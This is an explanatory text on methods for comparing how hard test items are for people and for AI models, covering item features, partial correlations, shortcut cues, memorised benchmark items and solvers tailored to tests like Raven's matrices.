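An *item feature* is a measurable property of an item, such as its length or the number of rules it contains. Some features make an item harder for almost any solver, so two solvers that work in different ways can still have similar difficulty profiles.

Suppose a test has puzzles of one to five steps, and a solver must get every step right. A person gets each step right 90 percent of the time and a program 80 percent. As the puzzles get longer, the person solves 90, 81, 73, 66 and 59 percent of them, and the program solves 80, 64, 51, 41 and 33 percent. The two lists correlate at more than 0.99, and would do so even if the person and the program carried out each step differently.

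In a matrix puzzle, a solver works out the rules behind a grid of patterns and fills in the missing cell. Donvito and Lieto cite a 2024 study by Zhang and Wang in which the language models Mistral and Llama did worse as the matrices became more complex. People do too, and so does CogSketch, which explicitly aligns the relations in different parts of a drawing. CogSketch and a language model work very differently, so doing worse on more complex matrices is poor evidence that either one reasons like a person.

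### Giving each feature a weight

The Austrian psychologist Gerhard Fischer published the *linear logistic test model* in 1973. It is a Rasch model in which an item's difficulty is a weighted sum of its features:

difficulty = constant + weight 1 × feature 1 + weight 2 × feature 2 + …

Each weight is the number of logits that one unit of a feature adds to an item's difficulty. In the strict form of the model, two items with the same features are equally hard, which is rarely true of real items. A researcher can relax this by estimating each item's difficulty with an ordinary Rasch model, then regressing those difficulties on the features to get the weights. The part of an item's difficulty that the features do not predict is its leftover difficulty.

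The researcher does this once for people and once for machines, and compares the weights first, then the leftovers. Here are invented difficulties, in logits, for six matrix puzzles. The puzzles' two features are the number of rules and whether any rule is a progression, in which a number rises or falls by a fixed amount.

| Rules | Progression | Human difficulty | Machine difficulty | Human leftover | Machine leftover |
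|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | −1.4 | −1.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | No | −0.6 | −1.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| 3 | No | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 1 | Yes | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.2 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | Yes | 1.2 | 1.3 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

For people, the constant is −2.2, each rule adds 0.9 logits and a progression adds 0.8. The last puzzle has three rules and a progression, so its predicted difficulty is −2.2 + 3 × 0.9 + 0.8, or 1.3. Its actual difficulty is 1.2, which leaves a residual of −0.1. For machines, each rule adds 0.6 and a progression adds 1.6.

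The two difficulty profiles correlate at 0.78, but the residuals left after fitting the two features correlate at −0.21, so all of the agreement comes from those features. With only six items and three fitted numbers per group, the correlation between residuals is very uncertain. A real comparison needs many more items than features.

The size of the weights also depends on how consistently a group answers. A single model that nearly always gives the same answer to an item will tend to have larger weights for every feature than a mixed group of people, so it is safer to compare the ratios between weights. In the example, a progression adds about as much difficulty as one extra rule for people but as much as 2.7 extra rules for the machines, which a difference in consistency can't explain.

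Comparing weights can also help explain differential item functioning (DIF). If progressions are especially hard for machines, many puzzles that contain one may show DIF against machines, and the weight for progressions shows what those puzzles have in common.

### Removing a feature, and removing too much

When there is only one feature, the correlation between the leftovers is called the *partial correlation*. A researcher can calculate it from three ordinary correlations:

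partial correlation = (human–machine − human–feature × machine–feature) / √((1 − human–feature²) × (1 − machine–feature²))

Suppose human and machine difficulty correlate at 0.60, and the number of rules correlates with human difficulty at 0.70 and with machine difficulty at 0.75. The partial correlation, which removes the effect of the number of rules, is (0.60 − 0.70 × 0.75) / √(0.51 × 0.4375) = 0.075 / 0.472, or 0.16. With 50 items, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.42, so there may be no agreement left beyond what the number of rules explains.

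A partial correlation can also remove too little of the effect of item features if those features are measured imperfectly. If the true complexity of the items is the only thing the two profiles share, and it correlates at 0.80 with human difficulty and 0.75 with machine difficulty, the profiles will correlate at 0.60. Controlling for a perfect measure of complexity would reduce that correlation to 0. With a measure whose reliability is 0.7, the partial correlation would be 0.31, which a researcher could easily mistake for a similarity between the solvers themselves.

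The opposite objection is that removing a feature may throw away real evidence, which statisticians call *over-control*. Extra rules might make a puzzle hard for people because they have to keep several partial results in mind. If a model fails because of a similar limit, the effect of extra rules is part of what it and people have in common, and the 0.16 correlation leaves that out. But the model might fail because puzzles with more rules need longer answers, which give it more chances to make a mistake. All three correlations could be the same in both cases, so no calculation from them alone can show which explanation is right. Researchers should report both 0.60 and 0.16, without treating the second as a correction of the first.

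Researchers need features for which rival mechanisms predict different effects. For example, the three rules in a puzzle can all be of one kind or of three different kinds, while the number of digits stays the same. Puzzles with three kinds of rule should be harder if difficulty depends on how many different relations a solver has to find, but not if it depends only on length. Another such feature is how common the right answer is, which affected GPT-4's counting.

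### The Digit Matrices

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Webb, Holyoak and Lu compared how several features of the items affect people and GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. They turned Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard test made of visual patterns, into text. Each of their Digit Matrices is a three-by-three grid of digits with the last cell missing. Most puzzles use one to three rules. Under each rule, a digit stays constant, rises or falls by 1 or 2, or comes from a set of three that appears in each row in a different order. The rest use a single logical rule, for example that one column contains every digit found in the other two.

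Forty students at the University of California, Los Angeles, attempted the puzzles, and GPT-3 did better on average. Its odds of a correct answer were 1.9 times the students' when it had to produce the answer and 6.3 times when it chose from a list. Across 32 subtypes of puzzle, the students' accuracy and GPT-3's correlated at 0.39, with a wide 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.05 to 0.65.

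Webb and colleagues also measured how much particular features lowered the odds of success. The table shows their odds ratios converted to logits, so a larger number means a larger increase in difficulty.

| Feature | Students | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle contains a progression | 0.89 | 2.66 |
| Each additional kind of rule | 0.49 | 1.39 |
| Matching digits not lined up (logic puzzles) | 0.65 | 2.81 |

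Every feature made the puzzles harder for both the students and GPT-3. The effects were about three to four times as large for GPT-3, which could be because its answers were more consistent. The ratio was largest for digits that do not line up, perhaps because GPT-3 relied on a digit's position more than people did, but the estimates are too uncertain to establish this.

Webb and colleagues conclude that GPT-3's performance had "many of the characteristics of a human-like analogical mapping process". The results are consistent with that, but many other processes would produce effects in the same direction. For example, a program that only copies digits from the same position in another cell would also do worse when the digits do not line up.

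The effect of additional kinds of rule is better evidence, because Webb and colleagues held the total number of rules constant. However, the number of kinds is related to whether a puzzle contains a progression. There are ten ways to choose three rules from three kinds if order does not matter. A progression appears in one of the three combinations that use one kind, four of the six that use two kinds, and the only one that uses all three. Puzzles with more kinds of rule could therefore be harder partly because more of them contain a progression. Estimating both weights in the same model would help to separate the two effects.

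The same paper reports a higher correlation for letter-string puzzles, 0.70 across 41 subtypes. In a typical puzzle, the solver sees "a b c d" become "a b c e" and has to decide what "i j k l" becomes. Harder versions add differences between the example string and the string to be changed, such as reversed order or doubled letters. Each added difference made the puzzles 0.42 logits harder for students and 0.67 logits harder for GPT-3. Because these differences make puzzles harder for both, they may account for much of the 0.70 correlation. A researcher could test this by calculating the correlation separately among puzzles with the same number of differences.

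The main results on the Digit Matrices have held up in later work. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), a new group of people did better than the original students but showed much the same trend as the number of rules increased. The results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closely matched those for GPT-3. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) gave the original puzzles to Mixtral-8x7B, a model that anyone can download, in a replication with the same main title as the original paper, *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The effects on the Digit Matrices were in the same direction and again statistically significant, but Mixtral did not beat people on the letter strings.

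These replications show that the effects are reliable, but not why they occur. If extra rules make puzzles harder for any solver, a new model should show the same effects. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* uses the Digit Matrices as its main example and describes comparing people's and models' accuracy, response times and errors across levels of complexity. Also comparing them on puzzles of equal complexity would test whether people and models find the same puzzles hard for reasons other than complexity.

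### A task without obvious markers of difficulty

Another approach is to choose a task in which an item's form reveals little about its difficulty. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, used *abductive reasoning*, which means finding the best explanation for what one observes. Arthur argues that a model might recognize from the arrangement of words like "all" and "some" that a logic problem is hard. A choice between two everyday explanations has no such pattern.

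Each of the 160 items gives the beginning and end of a short story and two possible explanations of what happened in between. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and "they" had to make something seem like part of the act. The right explanation is that Alec's phone rang during a performance, and the wrong one is that Alec jumped up in front of everyone. The two explanations differ in length by at most one word, so people could not simply pick the longer one.

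Arthur recruited 127 native English speakers in the United States and excluded seven who answered implausibly fast or unusually slowly. Each of the other 120 answered 40 items, so every item had about 30 human answers. Seven reasoning models and DeepSeek-V3, which has no special training in reasoning, answered all 160 items. People were right 78.8 percent of the time, and the models 82.5 to 89.4 percent.

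People and models tended to fail on the same items. The correlation between the share of people and the share of models that solved each item was 0.67 after controlling for prompt length (95 percent confidence interval about 0.57 to 0.75). People were right 85 percent of the time on items that at least three-quarters of the models got right, but 49 percent of the time on items that at least three-quarters of the models got wrong, which is no better than guessing between two options.

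Arthur also compared the number of tokens each model generated with the time people took to answer, following an earlier comparison that covered seven other reasoning tasks. Length matters a great deal here, because longer items take longer to read. Item length and human response time correlated at 0.67. These are the correlations between tokens and response time that remained after Arthur controlled for length:

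| Model | Accuracy | Partial correlation, tokens and human time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 82.5% | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.0% | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-235B | 84.4% | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.4% | 0.33 |
| Kimi-K2 | 88.1% | 0.30 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 86.9% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.4% | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.8% | 0.20 |

All eight correlations are statistically significant. The reasoning models all have higher correlations than DeepSeek-V3, but the difference between V3 and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, could be due to chance. The highest correlation accounts for about 35 percent of the variation in human response times that is not noise. The table reports single runs. Averaging 25 runs of GPT-OSS-20B, with more randomness in its choice of words, raised its correlation from 0.41 to about 0.55. Setting the randomness much higher than its developer recommends lowered the correlation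 to 0.22.

Controlling for length makes the response-time results more convincing, but it may do little for the accuracy results. A longer story takes more time to read but isn't necessarily harder to explain. If length correlated at only 0.1 with both human and model accuracy, controlling for it would leave the 0.67 correlation between the two almost unchanged. Other features could matter more, such as how familiar the events are, how many people the story involves, and how many words an explanation shares with the story.

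The most important uncontrolled feature may be how clearly one answer is better than the other. The original items were made by asking people to turn good explanations into bad ones with minimal changes, then using a language model to select the pairs that were hardest to tell apart. This could have favored pairs in which both explanations are reasonable. People would split about evenly on such items, and models would often disagree with the answer key, regardless of how either reasoned. Researchers could have new raters judge how plausible each explanation is, then check whether the correlation remains when the ambiguous items are removed.

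Arthur argues that the shared errors are evidence against memorization, because models that had seen the items in training should have got nearly all of them right. That follows only if the models had memorized nearly all the answers. A model that remembered the answers to 30 percent of the items and solved 80 percent of the rest would score 86 percent, close to the middle of the actual range, and its errors could still be concentrated on the items humans find difficult. The items have been public for years, and Arthur acknowledges that the models may have seen them. The errors show that the models had not memorized the whole test, but newly written items would be a much better check for memorization.

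### When more blanks hurt only people

A feature that makes items harder for people but not for models is evidence of a difference between them, if both face the same task. Tang, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding*, report an example from the GRE, a US graduate school admission test. Its text-completion questions are passages with one, two or three missing words. A solver that fills each blank separately should do worse as the number of blanks increases, because it must get every word right.

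Tang and colleagues found that their human testers' accuracy fell significantly as the number of blanks increased, while the models' accuracy showed no clear decline. They found the same contrast on math questions that the test's makers had labeled medium or hard. The researchers suggest that models may not be sensitive to difficulty as people define it.

The human results come from only five students, so they are weak evidence of the effect of an extra blank. The format may also matter, because each option in the paper's examples gives a word for every blank. A solver can reject an option as soon as one word doesn't fit, so more blanks can provide more clues. The questions came from published preparation materials, so models may have seen some of them with their answers.

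The same caution applies to similarities in reasoning. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, collected 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud about 30 problems and the written reasoning of 15 language models on the same problems. They used GPT-4.1 to identify 28 elements of reasoning in the transcripts, such as breaking a problem into parts or concentrating on the relevant details. Mostly the same elements predicted correct answers in people and models. The researchers suggest that these elements "could reflect what the problems demand of any reasoner", since people and models otherwise reasoned quite differently.

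People's and models' reasoning differed more clearly when it failed. GPT-4.1's ratings of logical coherence were 77 percent higher for people's correct reasoning than for their incorrect reasoning, but only about 10 percent higher for models' correct reasoning than for their incorrect reasoning. A model's reasoning usually stayed coherent even when it led to the wrong answer.

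## Checking for shortcuts and remembered answers

A *shortcut* is a cue that leads to the right answer without the reasoning the item is meant to test. Take the analogy "horse is to stable as chicken is to …". An adult works out that a horse lives in a stable and answers "chicken coop". A young child may ignore the horse and answer "egg", because eggs go with chickens. That answer is wrong, but the same approach would work on any item whose correct answer is the closest associate. A language model can take the same shortcut, or it may have seen the item and its answer in training. In both cases, its difficulty profile can resemble the human one even though it has not done the reasoning.

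### Analogies that children solve by association

In *Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?*, Johnson, ter Veen and colleagues (2025) studied this shortcut in 14,006 Dutch children aged 7 to 12, who had solved 872 analogies in an online learning game. Each analogy has the form "A is to B as C is to …", with five options that all have some association with C. They dropped 17 flawed items and gave the other 855 to eight language models. They also tested 120 adults on 30 items each.

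Five models did about as well as 12-year-olds, and Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o did about as well as adults. Children and every model except Claude found analogies harder when the two pairs of words were far apart in meaning, and when a wrong option was closer to the third word, C, than the right option was. Taken alone, these results could suggest that the models map relations as older children do.

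To measure association, Johnson and colleagues hid A and B, so a model saw only "chicken is to …". They then removed every item the model had solved this way and compared the model's and the children's scores on the remaining items.

| Model | All items | Only C shown | Remaining items | 11-year-olds, remaining items | 12-year-olds, remaining items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 60% | 80% | 37% | 44% |
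| GPT-4o | 85% | 58% | 76% | 37% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84% | 62% | 73% | 33% | 40% |
| Aya | 67% | 49% | 54% | 42% | 49% |
| XLM-V | 59% | 28% | 51% | 48% | 55% |
| Command-R | 57% | 42% | 50% | 47% | 53% |
| RobBERT | 56% | 29% | 51% | 48% | 54% |
| GPT-3 | 55% | 31% | 47% | 45% | 52% |

On the remaining items, the top four models in the table still did better than 12-year-olds, and the other four scored between 11- and 12-year-olds. Controlling for association therefore lowered a model's apparent age by a year at most. A preprint with the same title (Stevenson, ter Veen and colleagues, 2023) reported a drop of one to two years, but it covered 622 items and a different set of six models.

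Johnson and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on association, as young children do. The scores with only C shown are weaker evidence for this than they look. Random guessing among five options is right 20 percent of the time, so a model could reach 28 percent by knowing a tenth of the answers and guessing the rest. Adults solved 57 percent of the items from C alone, and few people would conclude that adults can't map relations. The scores show that association is enough to solve many of these items, but they don't show whether a solver uses it when it sees the whole analogy.

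Gemini failed all of the remaining items when it saw only C, but solved 73 percent of them when it also saw A and B, so it must have made some use of A and B. Seven-year-olds solved only 10 percent of the same items, half of what guessing would give. They were evidently drawn to particular wrong options, as a child who relies on association would be.

Other research on children supports this reading. *Context, cortex, and associations* describes a test item, "pig is to boar as dog is to …", in which "wolf" is right but "cat" is more closely associated with "dog". According to *Children's Failure in Analogical Reasoning Tasks*, an eye-tracking study found that young children looked less at the first two terms of an analogy than adults did and organized their search around the third.

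A child and a model that both answer "egg" may therefore both be using association, so their agreement is no evidence that the model maps relations, which the test was supposed to measure. Profiles can also agree when the methods differ, because a 12-year-old who maps relations and a model that associates will both solve the items whose answer is the closest associate. In this study, the models tended to choose different wrong options from the children, so it is uncertain whether both used association.

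Adults also rely on association when they have to produce their own answers. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, gave six newer models 846 analogies that people had already completed without answer options to choose from. Earlier work had found that similarity between individual words explained these human answers better than the analogy's relation did. Human raters judged that five of the six models preserved the relation slightly better than people, by up to 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. The advantage came from a minority of poor human answers and disappeared when the researchers compared only the most common answers. On a task like this, a model that always mapped the relation would look less human.

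### Wrong options that give away the answer

Shortcuts can also come from how the test was made. For *RAVEN*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2019) generated 70,000 matrix puzzles by computer, each with eight options. They made each wrong option by changing one attribute of the right answer, so that solvers would have to notice small differences.

If each wrong option differs from the right answer in only one feature, the options can give the answer away. Suppose the right answer is a large black square and the three wrong options are a small black square, a large white square and a large black circle. Three of the four shapes are large, three are black and three are squares. A solver can combine the most common size, color and shape to get the large black square without looking at the puzzle. A neural network trained on thousands of such sets can learn this rule from the options alone.

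Puzzles that are hard for people could also be hard for such a network. A slight change in size is harder to detect than a change from a square to a circle, both for a person who solves the matrix and for a network that only compares the answer options.

The remedy is to balance the options so that none stands out. Two sizes, two colors and two shapes give eight combinations. If all eight appear as options, each value occurs four times, and a solver that ignores the puzzle can't do better than one in eight. I-RAVEN, a corrected version of the set, follows this principle.

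Newer tests have flaws similar to RAVEN's. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 51 percent accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about images, for a model that saw only the answer options. Guessing among the ten options would give 10 percent.

### What each check can show

Researchers can test for shortcuts and remembered answers by changing what the model sees.

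| Check | If the model does as well as before | If it does worse |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the question or image | The options are enough to find the answer | The model uses the hidden part |
| Hide A and B in an analogy | Association with C is enough | The model uses the first pair |
| Replace the wrong options | Success did not depend on the old options | The old options gave away the answer, or the new ones are harder |
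| Reword the item | The model does not need the exact wording | It remembered the wording, or the new version is harder |
| Write new items of the same kind | Remembered answers are not needed, but shortcuts may be | Memory helped, or the new items are harder |
| Compare older items with recent ones | There is no sign of memory, unless the recent items are easier | Memory helped, or the recent items are harder |

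A researcher testing a claim about difficulty profiles should also calculate the AI's profile from the incomplete items and correlate it with the human one. Suppose the correlation is 0.60 with the full items. If it is 0.55 with the options alone, a shortcut could produce nearly all of the match. If it is 0.10, a shortcut in the options is a poor explanation for the match.

### Hiding part of the item

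*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) applies this check to a current model, GPT-6 Astra, on 522 tasks about images and other media. With the media removed, the model passed 67 tasks at least once in three attempts, but passed only four of them all three times. A model with a 50% chance of passing each attempt would have passed about ten of those 67 every time, so the results show little sign of a reliable shortcut. A single attempt per task would have made it hard to tell lucky guesses from real cues in the remaining material.

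A model that fails without the image may still be able to learn cues in the wording of the questions. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) recommends training a model on the text of some test items, then testing it on the text of the others. This training raised the score of a small model, Qwen2-7B, by 17.9 points on one test of spatial reasoning and 13.1 on another. It helped little on MMMU, a test of academic knowledge, even though GPT-4o could answer 52.3 percent of that test's multiple-choice questions without the image. These results suggest that models can answer spatial questions without images by learning repeated patterns in the wording, and MMMU questions by using general knowledge.

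Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, use item response theory to find items that don't require both the image and the text. They test many models on each item with both, with each alone and with neither, and fit one statistical model to all the answers. An item requires both if models are much more likely to answer it correctly with the image and text together than with the more helpful of the two alone. A question about the color of a sidewalk may fail this test, because "gray" is a good guess without the picture. The method also separately estimates the information in each item, because a chart question would look misleadingly hard if the tested models couldn't read charts.

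Models may use knowledge or reasoning, as well as superficial cues, to answer an incomplete item correctly. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the answer options from three multiple-choice tests. All 12 beat chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7 percent on ARC, a set of school science questions. The researchers then read 180 written explanations from three models. Some relied on superficial cues, but others recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the missing question. When a model guessed the question on ARC, the guess matched the original in 83 percent of the cases where the model answered correctly and 9 percent of those where it answered incorrectly. These explanations may not reflect how the models chose their answers, and the models could have remembered some of the questions.

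Replacing an answer option can show whether a model relied on a shortcut. In one example, the researchers hid a question asking which item best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat, and showed Gemini only the options: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini correctly picked the engine, but because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, Gemini chose the glass bottle.

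However, a model that can use a shortcut may not need it. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built a set of 820 questions to catch models that rely on the answer options even when they can see the question. They found no sign of this in 12 models.

### Answers the model has seen before

Training on test items can flatten a model's difficulty profile, because a model that remembers every answer has no hard items left, as with the ceiling problem. If it remembers only some answers, its profile depends on which ones, and that profile will look human if the items people find easy are also the most widely discussed.

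Suppose people solve four multiple-choice items 90, 70, 50 and 30 percent of the time. A model that does no reasoning has an 80, 60, 30 and 10 percent chance of remembering the respective answers, and otherwise guesses among four options. It will solve the items 85, 70, 47.5 and 32.5 percent of the time, and its success rates will correlate with the human ones at more than 0.99.

The effect reverses when the best-known items are the hard ones, as with riddles. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

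| Solvers | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Nine language models | 84.9% | 50.7% |

To check for memory, the researchers gave each model the first 40 percent of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The models reproduced up to 43 percent of the riddles almost exactly. A model that remembered a riddle was more likely to solve it but less likely to solve the altered version. This is good evidence that memory contributed to the reversed profile, because a general difference in skill would not help on one version and hurt on the other. The comparison with humans is less even because the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, and those people might also look for a trick that the altered version no longer contained. None of the models used extended reasoning, so the result may not apply to models that do.

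Asking a model to complete an item is a useful test for memory, but it can produce both false positives and false negatives. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) cites evidence that models can complete passages they never saw in training, and that a short period of further training can hide what a model has memorized. Another test hides one wrong option in a multiple-choice item and asks the model to supply it. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) treats success as strong evidence of memory, since the exact wording of a wrong option doesn't follow from the question. But models sometimes guessed the hidden option in newly written items, perhaps because the options followed a pattern, so the test needs new items as a baseline.

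Memorized test items are still a problem. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some recent models reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their prompts.

### Rewording items and writing new ones

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, treat a memorized item as a case of differential item functioning, because it is easier than it should be for the models that saw it. They compare each model's accuracy on the original wording and on a paraphrase. The advantage of the original wording was 18.7 percentage points larger in models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test items than in a model without that training. For two models trained only on legitimate practice material, the difference was −1.2 points.

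This comparison needs a model that was not trained on the test items, because paraphrasing can also make items harder. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best ending for a passage, paraphrasing made the endings harder and lowered accuracy by about 21 points even in models that had not memorized the items.

Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 publicly released models on the original items and on reworded ones, and the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997. This supports using the original items to find the best model, but not to compare difficulty profiles. If every model has memorized the same items, their ranking stays the same while those items become easier relative to the rest.

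Rewording test items also fails to reveal when a model remembers their content rather than their exact wording. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) trained two models on private facts that determined the right answers to programming tasks. This raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points on the original tasks and by 3.2 to 10.3 points on paraphrases. Recall was fairly easy in this setup because each paraphrase kept a unique key identifying the task. But *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also concludes that paraphrases expose only word-for-word memory, and that detecting other kinds requires new items.

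Researchers can also use new items to tell whether a model is remembering answers or using shortcuts. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, studied MNLI, a test in which the solver decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Models do surprisingly well on it even after researchers delete every noun. The models might remember the items, or they might use cues such as "not", which often signals a contradiction.

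The researchers had 168 new items written in the style of MNLI and 148 written to avoid its best-known cues. When they deleted the nouns, all eight language models kept more of their above-chance accuracy on the MNLI-style items (50 to 75 percent) than on the others (37 to 57 percent). When they instead kept only nouns and verbs, which meant deleting words like "not", all seven models they tested kept more on the other items. Memory can't explain this, because no model had seen the items. Usually only one person had checked each item. The two sets also differed in length, though that alone would not easily explain the reversal.

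With nothing deleted, the models solved 93 to 98 percent of the items that lacked the usual cues. So they could do the task without the shortcut, and we can't tell from their success on ordinary MNLI items which method they used.

### Comparing items by date

If writing new items is too expensive, a researcher can compare items published before and after a model's *training cutoff*, the date its training data end. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) does this with questions about events. Models were 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate on questions whose outcome was known before their cutoff.

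Older and newer items can differ in difficulty, though, which may create a gap in scores or hide one. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) compares mathematics problems from famous competitions, which models are more likely to have seen, with problems from lesser-known ones. Models did worse on the famous problems, and the paper concludes that any effect of memory is probably small. But the famous problems may simply be harder, and memory could then have raised scores on them considerably without closing the gap.

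Human results can help correct for this. *MathArena* (2025) uses the distribution of human scores to estimate how well a model should do on different competitions. QwQ-Preview-32B beat its estimate by about 40 percent, which *MathArena* treats as a sign of extreme exposure. This correction assumes that competitions that are harder for people are harder for models to a similar degree, so it can't serve as independent evidence on whether human and machine difficulty match.

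Comparing older and newer models on the same items is even less reliable, because newer models are usually more capable and more likely to have seen the items. When Xiao and Cheng tried this on a set of math problems, the estimated effect of exposure was positive or negative depending on how they averaged the items. A better method for a difficulty profile is to keep the models the same and calculate their correlation with people separately for items from before and after the latest cutoff. Both sets need a similar range of human difficulty, because a narrower range in one would distort the comparison.

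## Judging solvers built or trained to fit the test

A *tailored solver* is a program that someone designed, adjusted or trained to fit the test or the human data used to judge it. Its difficulty profile may match the human one because its designer built the match into it, knowingly or not. In the extreme case, a program could match the human profile almost perfectly without solving anything, by storing the share of people who solve each item and giving the right answer that often.

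Real programs are seldom that crude, but many contain some information from the test or from people:

| What the designer does | Example | What the program may take over |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the input by hand | Describes a picture to the program as "three striped bars" | Which details of the picture matter |
| Chooses rules for the test | Includes rotation because several items use it | What kinds of solution to look for |
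| Adjusts settings afterward | Changes a threshold until the program fails the hard items | Which items to fail |
| Trains on human answers | Feeds a language model people's choices | The difficulty profile itself |

Adjusting a program's settings can produce a match by luck. Suppose a program that works nothing like a person has a 5 percent chance of matching the human profile. If its designer tries 20 versions and reports the best one, the chance that at least one matches is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Versions of one program tend to resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 5 percent.

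### Raven's matrices

The best-studied examples are programs that solve Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test that John C. Raven developed in the 1930s. *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Yang and Kunda, 2023) traces such programs back to the 1960s. The standard version of the test has 60 items in five sets of 12 (A to E). Items get harder within each set and from one set to the next. The solver fills in the missing piece of a single image in set A, a two-by-two grid in set B, and a three-by-three grid in sets C to E.

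Different groups of people find much the same items hard on this test. Lovett and Forbus (2017), in *Modeling Visual Problem Solving as Analogical Reasoning*, gave sets C to E to American students and analyzed the answers of 40 of them. The share who solved each item correlated at 0.96 with the results of a large Estonian study. Published tables list how hard each item is, so before writing a program, a designer can look up which items it should fail if it is humanlike.

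Lovett, Forbus and Usher (2010), in *A Structure-Mapping Model of Raven's Progressive Matrices*, combined CogSketch and the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME) to solve the test. Their program follows Gentner's theory of *structure mapping*, in which people understand an analogy by lining up the relations in two situations. Suppose the top row of a matrix shows a large, a medium and a small circle, and the middle row shows the same with squares. The bottom row has a large triangle, a medium triangle and a gap. The program would solve it like this:

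1. CogSketch describes the shapes in each image and how they relate, for example that one is inside another.
2. SME compares neighboring images in the top row, finds which objects correspond, and records what changes. Here the object shrinks twice.
3. The program does the same for the middle row and compares the two records. They line up, because both rows contain two shrinking steps, even though the shapes differ.
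4. It tries each of the eight answer options in the gap, records the changes in the bottom row, and picks the option that best fits what the first two rows have in common. The small triangle wins.

If the first two rows don't line up well enough, the program tries another way of describing them, such as listing the shapes in each row instead of the changes. It has four of these strategies and tries them in a fixed order.

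### Four failures among the six hardest items

The program solved 44 of the 48 items in sets B to E, and the four it failed were among the six hardest for people. Lovett and colleagues estimate that this corresponds to a score of 56 out of 60 on the whole test, the 75th percentile for American adults. Donvito and Lieto also report 44 but convert it to a score of 55, at the 95th percentile.

If the program had failed four of the 48 items at random, the chance that all four would be among the six hardest would be about 1 in 13,000, because only 15 of the 194,580 possible sets of four come entirely from those six.

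So the failures were almost certainly not random. But random failure is a weak alternative to test against, because the hardest items tend to be the most complex, and complex items give any program more chances to fail. The six hardest items are all among the last three items of sets C, D and E. A program that lined up no relations and failed four of those nine items at random would have a 15 in 126 chance, or 12 percent, of producing the same result.

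The program also scores close to the maximum. It solves 44 items, so they all count as equally difficult for it, even though people find some of them much harder than others.

Lovett and Forbus ran a later version on the whole test. It solved 56 items and failed the last two in set D and the last two in set E. They counted one of these, E12, as a failure without running it, because it was hard to redraw and requires arithmetic that the program can't do. Even without E12, the program's three failures were all among the five hardest of the remaining 59 items, which would happen by chance about once in 3,250 tries.

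The later version solved C12 and E10, two of the six items that people find hardest. Lovett and Forbus suggest that C12 puts people off because the right answer contains overlapping shapes. The program's prediction lacked the overlap, so it matched the right option imperfectly. The same happened on three items that people find much easier, and the researchers add that C12 is the only one where the overlap is absent from the rest of the grid. This explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing which items were hard.

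Lovett and Forbus switched off parts of the program and noted which previously solved items it then failed. This showed which operations each item required, such as comparing the first and last images in a row or dividing shapes into new parts. Five of these requirements explained 48 percent of the variation in human difficulty across 31 items. Replacing one with a measure of memory load raised this to 63 percent, and replacing two others with a single new one raised it to 67 percent.

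Five predictors unrelated to difficulty would on average explain about 17 percent of the variation among 31 items, so chance does not account for these results. But part of the rise from 48 to 67 percent may come from choosing new predictors after seeing how the old ones did. Testing the final predictors on new items would show how much of the improvement is real.

### Geometric analogies

Donvito and Lieto also describe how SME and CogSketch handled 20 geometric analogies that Evans had used in the 1960s. In each, the solver sees how figure A becomes figure B and has to change figure C in the same way. The combined program chose the most popular human answer on all 20. But all 34 people in the comparison agreed on nine of the problems, and more than 90 percent agreed on another seven. Most competent solvers would match people on those 16, whatever method they used.

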